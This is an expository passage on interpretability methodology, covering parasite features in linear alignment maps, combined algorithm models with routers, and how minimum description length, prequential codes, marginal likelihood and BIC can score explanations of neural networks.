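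The size of the map also provides information that IIA alone does not. In the largest model, one- and two-layer maps became sufficient as training progressed, whereas a random model needed a more complex map. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommends deciding case by case.

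### Parasite features

One response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the lookup tables of the proof, but it leaves another way to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features* how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in the network's state. The inputs separate by some property along one direction, and pushing the state along the other changes the output. If a swap reads the property from the first direction and pushes along the second, the property appears to control the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

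Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" using one coordinate m, which is negative for "is" and positive for "are". They then add a neuron g that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Because g has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

Suppose the base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so m is, say, −0.5 in each. The states, written as (g, m), are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). They differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal between the two axes is (1, 1). Swapping along the diagonal therefore moves the base to (0, 0.5), where the model answers "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, even though the gender neuron affects nothing.

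In general, an intervention on one coordinate of a linear map changes the base state $h_b$ to

$$h_b + \langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

where r is the direction that the map reads from and w the direction that it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps allow them to differ, and can amplify a small difference between two inputs into a large push.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a parasite feature exists if the amplification can be strong enough for inputs that differ in the property and weak enough for inputs that share it. Suppose that each class lies at least d from zero along the separating direction, on its own side, and has a spread of at most s. Along the steering direction, let the output be settled beyond a threshold of ±t, let M be the largest distance of any state from zero, and let G be the smallest distance of any state from a threshold. The push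 a per unit of difference must satisfy

$$\frac{M+t}{2d} \;<\; a \;<\; \frac{G}{s}$$

The left side ensures that a swap between classes crosses the threshold, and the right side ensures that a swap within a class doesn't. The condition is easiest to meet if the classes are tight and far apart, which is common for properties that a network represents clearly. A rotation can't amplify, so it needs the stronger condition that d itself exceeds M + t and the spread within each class is small in both directions.

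### Parasites in trained language models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their maps apply a rotation and then linearly transform just two coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The intervention swaps one of those two coordinates.

The first experiment used the false claim that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. On Pythia-1B, the new map, trained on 400 pairs of sentences, had strong effects on held-out sentences in many layers, and a rotation had weaker but noticeable effects. Scores are the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the predicted verb, so a score of 2.5 means the odds rise about twelvefold. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the new map scored 2.46 and a rotation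 did just as well, at 2.53.

A second experiment tested a more plausible claim, that Llama-3.1-8B computes a variable recording whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A public benchmark for interpretability methods proposes this algorithm. Rotations don't locate the variable, but the new map appeared to. With "27 and 64" as the base and "18 and 11" as the source, a swap that removes the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81.

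Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to add or subtract n when the carry changes, for every n from 1 to 9. Each version reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 because of a carry. High accuracy for a change of 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the carry this way.

They also erased the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of 0.13 percentage points. The drop is slightly larger than expected by chance, but tiny for a variable the model supposedly needs to add correctly. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for an erased component, so this test can't prove that the dimensions are unused.

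The geometry provides further evidence. If a feature is genuine, an input should already lie in the region that produces its own output. This held for the real rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. But for the two suspicious features, the inputs separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space while the outputs changed along the other, and all the inputs lay in a middle region where the output did not change.

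Testing on new words doesn't catch this problem. In another experiment, the model read sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" and then judged the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. The training and test sentences shared no topic words or adjectives, but on the test sentences a swap between topics still raised the relative probability of the predicted label by a factor of 37 on average. The map for the random Pythia model had failed on new names because it relied on particular names, but a parasite feature generalises because its two directions are real and only the link between them is spurious.

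Showing that a link is spurious can be hard. The definition requires the two directions to be causally unrelated within the model, and Sutter and colleagues have no formal test for this. They accept a link as spurious if the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or if the directions don't interact in the model's computation. The first condition clearly holds for gender and verb number. It doesn't hold for carrying and adding ten, so the argument in that case depends on the geometry, the erasure test and the nine absurd alternatives. A model might also represent the carry non-linearly, in which case the hypothesis would be right even though the map found the wrong thing.

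An older dispute concerns a similar illusion, in which a direction separates inputs but has no effect on the output. Critics of the interventions considered any use of such a direction misleading. Others replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along it. The experiments with ±n are harder to dismiss with that reply, because the same procedure accepts ten incompatible accounts of what a carry does.

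Parasite features could make each algorithm in a combined model succeed on some inputs, in a pattern regular enough to beat a noise baseline. Pîslar and colleagues used rotations, which allow parasite features only under stricter conditions, but their maps swapped up to 256 dimensions at once instead of one. Whether parasite features contributed to their results is unknown.

### The choice of candidates

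More than one algorithm may fit even with a fixed map and no router. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* summarises Méloux and colleagues' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. An algorithm that passes every test may therefore not be the only one that does. A parasite feature is a different problem, because an algorithm could in principle be the only one that fits and still be spurious.

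This matters for mixtures because the researcher decides which candidates to try. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. They wrote down six for addition, not counting the trivial model, which allow 15 pairs and 20 triples. A list of 20 candidates would allow 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Under the noise baseline, searching through more candidates does not by itself inflate fit much. If a researcher tries ten unrelated algorithms and keeps the one with the largest cell, the estimates in the table rise by at most one input. Fit rises much more if every algorithm keeps its own cell, as in the example where three algorithms cover 73% of 64 inputs. It can rise even more if the researcher looks at the failures first and designs the next candidate to cover them, because that candidate's successes are then no longer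 random.

A candidate can also contain a router. For example, P could be X + Y if X is at most 3 and Y + Z otherwise, with the output adding whichever number is missing. This is formally a single algorithm, but it switches between two methods as a combined model does. It makes more predictions than a combined model, because swaps between the two groups now have a definite outcome. With (2, 5, 4) as the base and (5, 1, 3) as the source, P becomes 1 + 3 = 4 and the output should be 4 + 4 = 8. But a researcher who can add conditions freely can keep adding them until no failures remain. A penalty on the number of algorithms would not count these conditions, since the number stays at one.

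## Minimum description length: charging an explanation in bits

A penalty on the number of algorithms doesn't count the conditions inside an algorithm, the entries in a routing table or the numbers in an alignment map. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures all of these in bits. It favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest message from which someone could recover both the hypothesis and the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, and Grünwald's 2007 book *The Minimum Description Length Principle* is the standard account.

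For neural networks, the data are the outcomes of interventions. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the list of swaps, but only the sender has run the network and knows its output after each one. The receiver must recover every output exactly. An explanation helps if the receiver can use it to predict outputs, because the sender then has to correct only the mistakes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, as messages of this kind.

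### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible answer a codeword made of 0s and 1s. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, so a receiver can tell where each codeword ends without separators. With 0, 10 and 01, the string 010 could mean either 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0.

Short codewords are scarce, because using 0 as a codeword rules out every other codeword that starts with 0. The Kraft inequality states the limit exactly. A prefix code with codeword lengths $l_1, l_2, \dots$ exists if and only if

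$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1$$

The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) represents each codeword by the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it. A codeword of length l has an interval of length $2^{-l}$. In a prefix code these intervals can't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of codeword lengths satisfies the inequality, we can place the corresponding intervals side by side between 0 and 1, longest interval first, and read off the codewords.

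Numbers that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, so every prefix code corresponds to a probability distribution, and every distribution P corresponds to a code that uses $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits for the answer x. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. These lengths need not be whole numbers, since the sender can encode a long sequence of answers together and lose almost nothing to rounding.

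The sender and receiver must agree on the code before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the sender could use the single digit 1 as the codeword for whatever happened. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has at most a $2^{-k}$ chance of compressing purely random data by more than $k$ bits. For 20 bits, that chance is less than one in a million, so substantial compression is evidence of a regularity in the data.

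### A message in two parts

The simplest MDL method sends the hypothesis H first and then the data D with its help, and picks the H with the smallest total:

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

The second term is $-\log_2 P(D\mid H)$, so it shrinks as the hypothesis fits the data better. The first term grows with every detail added to improve the fit. A detail is worthwhile if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first.

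In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to explanations of neural networks. The first term is the explanation's complexity, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. They look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a chosen limit, rather than minimizing the sum, because researchers can inspect a network without the noise that affects most measurements. This limit plays the same role as Pîslar and colleagues' threshold λ, and someone still has to choose it. Minimizing the sum avoids that choice because it weights a bit of complexity and a bit of error equally.

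### Turning IIA into bits

Suppose there are N outcomes, A possible answers, and a share e of outcomes that the algorithm gets wrong, so e = 1 − IIA. For each outcome, the sender says whether the prediction was right. This costs h(e) bits on average, where

$$h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

is the binary entropy. If the prediction was wrong, the sender also names the right answer among the other A − 1, at a cost of $\log_2(A-1)$ bits. The whole message then costs

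$$L(D\mid H)=N\,\big[\,h(e)+e\log_2(A-1)\,\big]$$

In the addition task, the sum of three numbers from 1 to 10 lies between 3 and 30, so A = 28.

| | Marking failures | Correcting failures | Bits per outcome | Bits for 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA 70% (e = 0.30) | 0.88 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 2,308 |
| IIA 95% (e = 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 524 |
| No prediction | – | – | 4.81 | 4,807 |

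An algorithm with an IIA of 70% thus saves about half of the message. The same IIA saves much less in a task with true-or-false answers. The correction takes no bits there, because only one other answer is left, but the sender needs only one bit per outcome even without an explanation. An IIA of 70% reduces this to 0.88 bits, a saving of 12%. The conversion to bits therefore reflects how easy the answers are to guess, which IIA alone does not.

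The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely. If many failures share a pattern, e.g. the network often gives the base's own sum as if there had been no intervention, a code that exploits the pattern will be shorter. Someone looking for a better hypothesis can start with these patterns.

The receiver also needs to know e. Parameter estimates from N outcomes are uncertain by roughly $1/\sqrt N$, so there is little point in sending them more precisely. Each parameter therefore takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits, or about 5 bits for e with 1,000 outcomes.

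### The bill for a combined model

For a combined model with several algorithms $A_j$, the message has four kinds of items:

$$L=\sum_j L(A_j)+L(\text{router})+\sum_j L(\text{map}_j)+L(\text{exceptions})$$

The exceptions are the corrections just described. The table gives the approximate number of bits needed for the earlier example, which splits the prompts by the size of X. We assume that the sender transmits all 999,000 outcomes for pairs of different prompts.

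| Item | What the sender transmits | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The formulas for X + Y first and Y + Z first | 72 bits |
| Router, as a table | One of three cells for each of 1,000 prompts | 1,585 bits |
| Router, as a rule | The variable X and two cut-off points | about 7 bits |
| One alignment map | A 64-dimensional subspace, 10 bits per number | 2.9 million bits |
| Exceptions | 999,000 outcomes at an IIA of 95% | 524,000 bits |
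| For comparison: no explanation | 999,000 outcomes at 4.81 bits | 4.8 million bits |

**Algorithms.** The 72-bit length assumes a language with eight symbols (the five variables, "+", "=" and an end-of-line mark), so each symbol takes three bits. "P = X + Y, O = P + Z" takes 12 symbols, or 36 bits. A condition inside an algorithm would require more symbols, so it would no longer add zero bits. If both sides had agreed on a list of six candidates, naming one would take only 2.6 bits, but the list couldn't include an algorithm that someone designed after looking at the failures.

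A router written as a table needs $\log_2 3$ bits for each prompt if the three cells are equally likely, while a router written as a rule has the same length however many prompts it covers. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation's description length should include its router. How much the router's length matters also depends on the number of outcomes. If a router raises IIA from 70% to 95%, it saves 1,784 bits on 1,000 sampled swaps, barely more than the table needs. On all 999,000 swaps it saves 1.78 million bits, so the table's length hardly matters.

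**Alignment maps.** The description length includes the bits needed to specify the alignment map, even though the receiver can run the algorithm without it, because researchers choose the map that makes the outcomes fit best. With $2^b$ maps to choose from, some map could save about $b$ bits by luck even if the outcomes were random. Adding $b$ bits for the choice cancels this advantage.

Determining b is hard because the entries of a rotation are real numbers. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, a probability density over such numbers doesn't give an exact value a code length, so a two-part code has to state a finite precision. At $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per number, each entry takes about 10 bits. Each 256-dimensional subspace in the addition study would then take about 11 million bits, more than twice as many as sending every outcome with no explanation.

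This penalty is too large, because slightly different subspaces often lead to the same predictions and so needn't be specified so exactly. Grünwald also warns that the rule of $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per parameter generally holds only when there are far fewer parameters than observations, which isn't the case here. Comparing map sizes is still informative. Pîslar and colleagues found stable results with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, so under any reasonable way of counting bits the smallest map would be the best choice, whereas IIA gives no reason to prefer it.

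### Making the trivial model pay

A penalty for complexity makes the problem of the trivial model worse. If researchers add the penalty to IIA as usually measured, the trivial model scores best in every comparison. It has no exceptions, needs no router, and its map can be the entire state of a layer. Any other algorithm needs a longer description and can at best match its perfect IIA. A limit on the error doesn't help, because the trivial model stays within every limit. Gauderis and colleagues face the same problem, since calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but uninformative. They require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each component does.

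For swaps, the equivalent is to fix a set of interventions whose outcomes depend on intermediate steps. Suppose the sender has to transmit the outcomes of 1,000 swaps in a subspace that may carry X + Y. The trivial model specifies what happens when the whole sum is replaced, but it has no variable for part of the sum. It therefore predicts nothing here, and the outcomes cost 4.81 bits each, or 4,807 in total. (A receiver who knows that middling sums are more common than extreme ones could manage with about 4.4 bits each.)

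The trivial model still needs 4.75 bits per pair if it predicts the source's sum on these swaps too. If the subspace really carries X + Y, that prediction is right only when Z is the same in base and source, which happens in 10% of pairs. The algorithm that adds X and Y first, with an IIA of 70%, needs 2,308 bits in total for the outcomes and 36 for its formula. It beats the trivial model if its map takes less than about 2,400 bits to describe.

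With such a set, strength and faithfulness can both be measured in bits. Suppose a combined model predicts 60% of the swaps without error and leaves the rest to the trivial model. Encoding the outcomes then takes an average of 0.4 × 4.81 = 1.92 bits each, the same as for a single algorithm with an IIA of about 76% on all the swaps. The combined model also needs bits to describe its router and additional maps, so the single algorithm would be the better explanation.

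### Why all hypotheses need the same interventions

Code lengths are comparable only if they are for the same data, just as two file-compression programs should be compared on the same file. The usual tests of algorithms don't meet this condition. To test P = X + Y, researchers swap the subspace they found for X + Y, and to test P = Y + Z, they swap a different subspace. Even if the pairs of prompts are the same, the swaps put the network into different states, so the outcomes are different data. One algorithm could score higher merely because the outcomes of its swaps are easier to predict.

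In a combined model, the router also influences which data are collected. Pîslar and colleagues score each cell with the map of the algorithm assigned to it, so moving a prompt to another cell changes both what they do to the network and what they expect it to answer.

A common set of swaps avoids this. Researchers list the swaps in terms of the network alone, giving the layer, the directions to replace, the base and the source. For each outcome on the list, a hypothesis must then make a prediction, or the message has to encode that outcome at full length. The message must now also include the alignment map, because the receiver needs it to work out what each swap means for the algorithm.

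The list should also include swaps outside the subspace that a hypothesis identifies. If a subspace carries X + Y at some layer, the later layers must get Z from the rest of the state. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping everything except that subspace should then produce 4 + 6 = 10. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such tests matter in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten systems with known explanations, deliberately broke some of the explanations, and checked whether over thirty metrics could distinguish the valid ones from the broken ones. The only metrics that did so reliably were based on interventions, including interventions on variables that the explanation left out. Versions of MDL and the Bayesian information criterion computed from ordinary inputs and outputs were among those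 that failed, so a complexity penalty can't make up for a lack of interventions.

Scoring on the common set penalizes combined models as Pîslar and colleagues define them, because these models make no usable prediction for swaps between cells. In the earlier example, 66% of pairs are between cells. Encoding their outcomes would take an average of 3.17 bits per swap over the whole set, even if everything else took no bits. A single algorithm with an IIA of 70% needs only 2.31 bits per swap. An algorithm with the routing condition built in does make predictions for swaps between cells, so it could save many of these bits by using a few more symbols.

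No choice of list is neutral, however. Adding a thousand swaps in an irrelevant subspace favours any hypothesis that happens to describe what goes on there. Researchers thus have to decide which behaviour is worth explaining, and they should do so before they see how the hypotheses perform.

### Pricing by prediction

The prequential code, also called the online code, avoids having to price parameters by hand. The sender transmits the outcomes one at a time. Before each one, the receiver makes a probabilistic prediction $q_t$ from the outcomes so far. The sender then encodes the actual outcome with the corresponding code, and both sides learn from it. If $x_t$ is the outcome that actually occurs, the total is the sum of the losses:

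$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q_t(x_t)}$$

The sender doesn't transmit any parameters, because the receiver starts from the same settings and can reproduce every step of the same learning procedure. Encoding the data with a flexible hypothesis still takes more bits, because it predicts badly until there is enough data to settle its parameters. Bayesian codes, which average over parameter values, have a similar effect.

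The failure rate e is a simple example. The receiver could predict the next failure from the share of failures so far, but after two successes that estimate would be zero, and a failure would then take infinitely many bits to encode. The usual remedy is to start the counts at one success and one failure. With 300 failures in 1,000 outcomes, marking the failures then takes 886 bits instead of 881. The two-part code used the same 5 extra bits to send e.

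For routers, too, the code length depends on how they generalise. Suppose that the base alone determines which of two algorithms applies, that this algorithm is always right, and that the two never make the same prediction. If the assignment has no pattern, the receiver can only give each prediction a probability of one half when a prompt first appears as the base. Encoding that outcome takes one bit, and later outcomes for the same base take none. For 1,000 prompts the total is 1,000 bits, the same as for a routing table with one bit per prompt. If instead the first algorithm applies whenever X is at most 5, a receiver that looks for simple rules will soon predict the algorithm for new prompts as well, and the total stops growing.

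For alignment maps, researchers can reverse the roles, so that the receiver has the frozen network but doesn't know the algorithm, and the sender transmits the answers that the algorithm predicts. To guess them, the receiver performs each swap with the current map and reads off the network's output probabilities. Alignment search already trains the map to match these answers, and its cross-entropy loss is a code length up to a change of units. Researchers can therefore get a prequential code length by adding up the losses from the first pass through fresh training data, each recorded before the update. Pîslar and colleagues trained the addition maps on 256,000 examples in batches of 1,280, so the sum would cover 200 batches.

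The result is a length in bits for learning one map, and it doesn't require choosing a precision. But it can't rank algorithms directly, because each algorithm predicts different answers and so has its own message. It also depends on the order of the data and on the training procedure, so a map will look complex if the optimizer is slow to find it.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examine how such a total relates to the learned parameters. They subtract the final trained model's loss on the same data, which leaves the regret, the extra bits used while learning. They prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. On two standard image datasets, the regret also had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.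 These results support using the regret as a measure of complexity, although an upper bound may be well above the true value.

### The choice of description language

These description lengths all depend on the language in which the explanations are written. With the eight symbols above, the trivial model written as "P = X + Y + Z, O = P" takes 36 bits, the same as the algorithm that adds X and Y first. Written without the idle variable P, it takes 24. A language with a single symbol for the sum of all inputs would make it shorter still. In the Boolean task, a language that includes De Morgan's laws as a basic operation would shorten the description of the algorithm that uses them. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

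The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print the data differ by at most a constant c that doesn't depend on the data. This holds because one can write a translator from one language to the other and put it in front of the program. For very long data, c becomes negligible compared with the total. According to *Meaningful Information*, one can also read the shortest program as a two-part code, with one part for a machine and the other for the input that makes this machine produce the data.

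The theorem guarantees little for small samples. All 4,032 outcomes for one algorithm in the Boolean task take at most 4,032 bits. Even a 100-character translator takes 800 bits at 8 bits per character, which is enough to reverse a ranking that depends on a few dozen bits. The theorem also doesn't apply to restricted languages such as the one with eight symbols. In addition, no program can find the shortest description in every case.

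A more powerful language isn't always safer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* constructs a map that makes any algorithm fit. Written as a table, this map would be enormous, but for a finite set of inputs, a short program with access to the network could work out each entry by search. A general-purpose language can therefore describe the map in few bits, even though it explains nothing. Fixing a common set of swaps in advance provides some protection, because the map then no longer determines which states the network is put into.

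Some guarantees survive a change of language. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a standard bound for a rule that fits all n randomly drawn observations. If the rule takes $\ell$ bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases of the same kind is at most

$$\frac{\ell\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A three-way routing table for the 64 Boolean inputs takes 101 bits, counting only the router. Guaranteeing an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence would then take about 1,470 random swaps without a failure, compared with about 160 for a 7-bit rule. If another language makes every description at most twice as long, the bound at most doubles. But the shortest rule that fits may be different in the new language, and the two rules may disagree on other kinds of cases. This is often harmless for prediction, but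 someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs needs the right rule.

The choice of language thus matters more when the difference in length is small. Convention determines whether a formula takes 24 or 36 bits. But changing the language can't shorten most irregular routing tables for 1,000 prompts by much, because no language has enough short descriptions for all the possible tables. In any language fixed in advance, fewer than one in a million of the three-way tables can have a description more than 21 bits shorter than the full 1,585.

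## Marginal likelihood and the Bayesian information criterion

A two-part code has to state every parameter at some finite precision, and under the usual rule this made alignment maps implausibly expensive. Bayesian statisticians avoid the problem by averaging over parameters instead of stating them. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define the marginal likelihood of a hypothesis M as the probability of generating the data D if one draws M's parameters θ at random from a prior:

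$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

The prior p(θ | M) specifies how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the data.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which leaves no parameter to choose. The other is that it lands heads with an unknown probability θ, where all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. Under the second hypothesis, a particular sequence with k heads has the marginal likelihood

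$$\int_0^1\theta^k(1-\theta)^{10-k}\,d\theta=\frac{k!\,(10-k)!}{11!}$$

| Heads | Fair coin | Best-fitting θ | Average over all θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00119 | 0.00043 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.00098 | 0.03874 | 0.00909 |

A fair coin is a special case of a coin with unknown bias θ, so the best-fitting θ always gives at least as high a likelihood as the fair coin, but the average over θ can be lower. With six heads in ten flips, the fair coin's marginal likelihood is 2.3 times that of the coin with unknown bias, because most values of θ make such a balanced sequence unlikely. With nine heads, the coin with unknown bias has the higher marginal likelihood by a factor of 9.

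The penalty arises because the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the 1,024 possible sequences must sum to 1. A hypothesis that can accommodate many sequences therefore assigns less probability to each. If each sequence is instead given its probability under the parameter value that fits it best, the total is 4.66, so these can't be the probabilities of any hypothesis fixed in advance.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate it with the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers once tried to explain by an undiscovered planet or orbital debris. General relativity also fits the orbit but is compatible with hardly any other, so its marginal likelihood is much higher.

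### A likelihood for interventions

An algorithm proposed for a network predicts one output for each swap. If every other output has probability zero, a single wrong prediction reduces the algorithm's marginal likelihood to zero. An interpretability hypothesis therefore also needs an error model, which specifies how probable the other outputs are.

The simplest error model for the addition task has one parameter, the error rate e. The network outputs the predicted sum with probability 1 − e and each of the other 27 sums with probability e/27. If swaps fail independently, the likelihood of N outcomes with F failures is

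$$(1-e)^{N-F}\left(\frac{e}{27}\right)^{F}$$

Because the network is deterministic, e describes the researcher's ignorance about which swaps will fail, not noise in the network. The weighted formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives a probability for every answer, so it needs no separate error model. But they measure fit by the similarity between averaged distributions, which is not a likelihood. To calculate a likelihood, they would have to use the answers to individual interventions.

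Take an algorithm with an IIA of 70% on 1,000 swaps. If all error rates are equally plausible beforehand, its marginal likelihood is about $2^{-2313}$. The prequential code from the previous section needs the same 2,313 bits if it starts its counts at one success and one failure. The reason is that the marginal likelihood can be written as a product of predictions:

$$p(D\mid M)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M)$$

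The marginal likelihood is the product of the predicted probability of each outcome given the earlier ones, as in a prequential code, so its negative logarithm is a code length for the data.

This length doesn't include the bits needed to state M. Bayes' rule multiplies the marginal likelihood by the prior probability P(M), and $-\log_2 P(M)$ corresponds to L(H) in the two-part code. A formula that takes 36 bits to state has a prior probability of $2^{-36}$. Comparing marginal likelihoods alone assumes that all the hypotheses have the same prior probability. *On Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2024) makes this assumption and names the neglect of model complexity as a limitation.

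### From the integral to a parameter count

The integral has an exact solution for a single error rate, but rarely for hundreds of parameters. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior doesn't help much, because almost none of the draws fit the data. Schwarz proposed an approximation in 1978 that requires only the best fit and the number of parameters. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, describe the reasoning behind it:

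1. With many observations, the likelihood is negligible except near its maximum, at the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$.
2. Near the maximum, the logarithm of the likelihood is approximately quadratic, and its curvature grows in proportion to the number of observations n. A smooth prior is almost constant there.
3. The integrand is therefore approximately a bell curve in d dimensions, where d is the number of parameters. With I for the curvature per observation (the Fisher information matrix), the integral is

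$$p(D\mid M)\approx p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)\;p(\hat\theta\mid M)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}|I|^{-1/2}$$

4. After taking logarithms, only the best fit and one other term keep growing with n. Dropping the rest gives the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(M)=\log p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)-\frac d2\log n$$

The first three steps are the Laplace approximation. Many textbooks multiply BIC by −2, so that lower values are better. The penalty arises because n observations determine a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so only about that fraction of its prior range fits well. Averaging the likelihood over the prior for d parameters therefore gives a value smaller than the maximum by a factor of about $n^{d/2}$. In bits, the penalty is $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ per parameter, the same as in the two-part code.

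The approximation can be good even for small samples. For the coin with unknown bias, BIC gives 11.4 bits for six heads and 6.4 for nine, while the exact values are 11.2 and 6.8.

BIC is also consistent for a wide range of problems, meaning that with enough data it almost certainly selects the smallest true model. This is a weak argument for its particular penalty, because a penalty that grows only with log log n is enough for consistency, as Robert and Rousseau (2016) note in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*. The stronger argument for BIC is that it approximates the marginal likelihood, but it may not do so for mixtures.

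### Parameters of an unused algorithm

The derivation requires the likelihood to have a single peak that is curved in every direction. Mixtures violate this condition if they have more parts than are needed to fit the data. Drton and Plummer give the example of a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. Its three parameters are the weight α of the first distribution and the two means. Suppose the data come from only one such distribution. The mixture can match it if α is zero, in which case the first mean has no effect, or if both means are equal, in which case α has no effect. In both cases the well-fitting parameters form a line instead of a point. The Fisher information matrix has no inverse on these lines, so the model is called singular.

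Combined models have the same problem. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, the three numbers that set the bell curve's width are undetermined when the positional weight is zero. More generally, if an algorithm has zero weight, its alignment map could be anything.

A larger region of good parameters makes the average over the prior higher, so BIC's penalty is too large. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory of singular models, replaced d/2 by a learning coefficient λ. It measures how quickly the well-fitting region shrinks as n grows. The prior probability of parameters whose predictions are within about 1/n of the truth (in Kullback-Leibler divergence) falls roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$. For regular models λ = d/2, while singular models can have a smaller value. The marginal likelihood is then

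$$\log p(D\mid M)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)-\lambda\log n+(m-1)\log\log n$$

where m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1.

For the mixture of two normals, λ is 3/2 if the data come from two distinct distributions, as expected from the parameter count, and 3/4 if they come from only one. Drton and Plummer checked this with 200 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes n from 50 to 100. They divided the marginal likelihood by the likelihood under the true distribution and plotted twice the logarithm of the result against log n. The slope should be −2λ, which is −3 for two distributions and −1.5 for one. The observed slopes were −2.98 and −1.62, respectively.

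The difference can be large for combined models. Suppose the extra algorithm has a weight and 20 parameters of its own, and there are 1,000 independent outcomes. BIC adds 21 × 5 = 105 bits for it. If the network never uses this algorithm, its 20 parameters have no effect at weight zero, and the true penalty is at most about 5 bits, assuming the prior gives weights near zero a reasonable probability. Researchers using BIC would therefore tend to accept too few algorithms.

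Choosing the right coefficient is circular, because λ depends on how many components are needed to describe the data, which is what researchers want to find out. Drton and Plummer address this with the singular BIC. For a two-component mixture, they average two approximations, one with λ = 3/4 and the other with λ = 3/2, weighted by the approximate marginal likelihoods of the one-component and two-component models. The two-component marginal likelihood is also the quantity being calculated, so it appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one positive solution. For larger mixtures, the calculation starts with the smallest model and works upwards.

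Suppose that adding a second normal distribution triples the maximum likelihood of 100 observations. BIC then favours the single distribution by 33 to 1, while the singular BIC favours it by only 1.7 to 1. In one simulation, Drton and Plummer tried to recover the rank of a regression matrix, which is another singular problem. With 300 observations and a true rank of 5, BIC chose 3 or 4 in nearly every run, while the singular BIC usually chose 5. With 1,000 observations, both were almost always right. The singular BIC also found the correct number of components with fewer observations when the data came from a mixture of four binomial distributions.

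Robert and Rousseau object that this method requires researchers to know the learning coefficients in advance, so it loses the convenience that made BIC popular. They ask why one shouldn't compute the marginal likelihood itself. Upper bounds on the coefficients can be enough, as they were for the binomial mixtures, but someone would still have to derive them for each kind of combined model.

### Searching over routing tables

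A hard partition leads to the opposite error. BIC counts continuous parameters, and a routing table has none. Two combined models that each have one error-rate parameter therefore get the same penalty, even if one routes all prompts by a fixed rule and the other uses the best of $3^{1000}$ routing tables.

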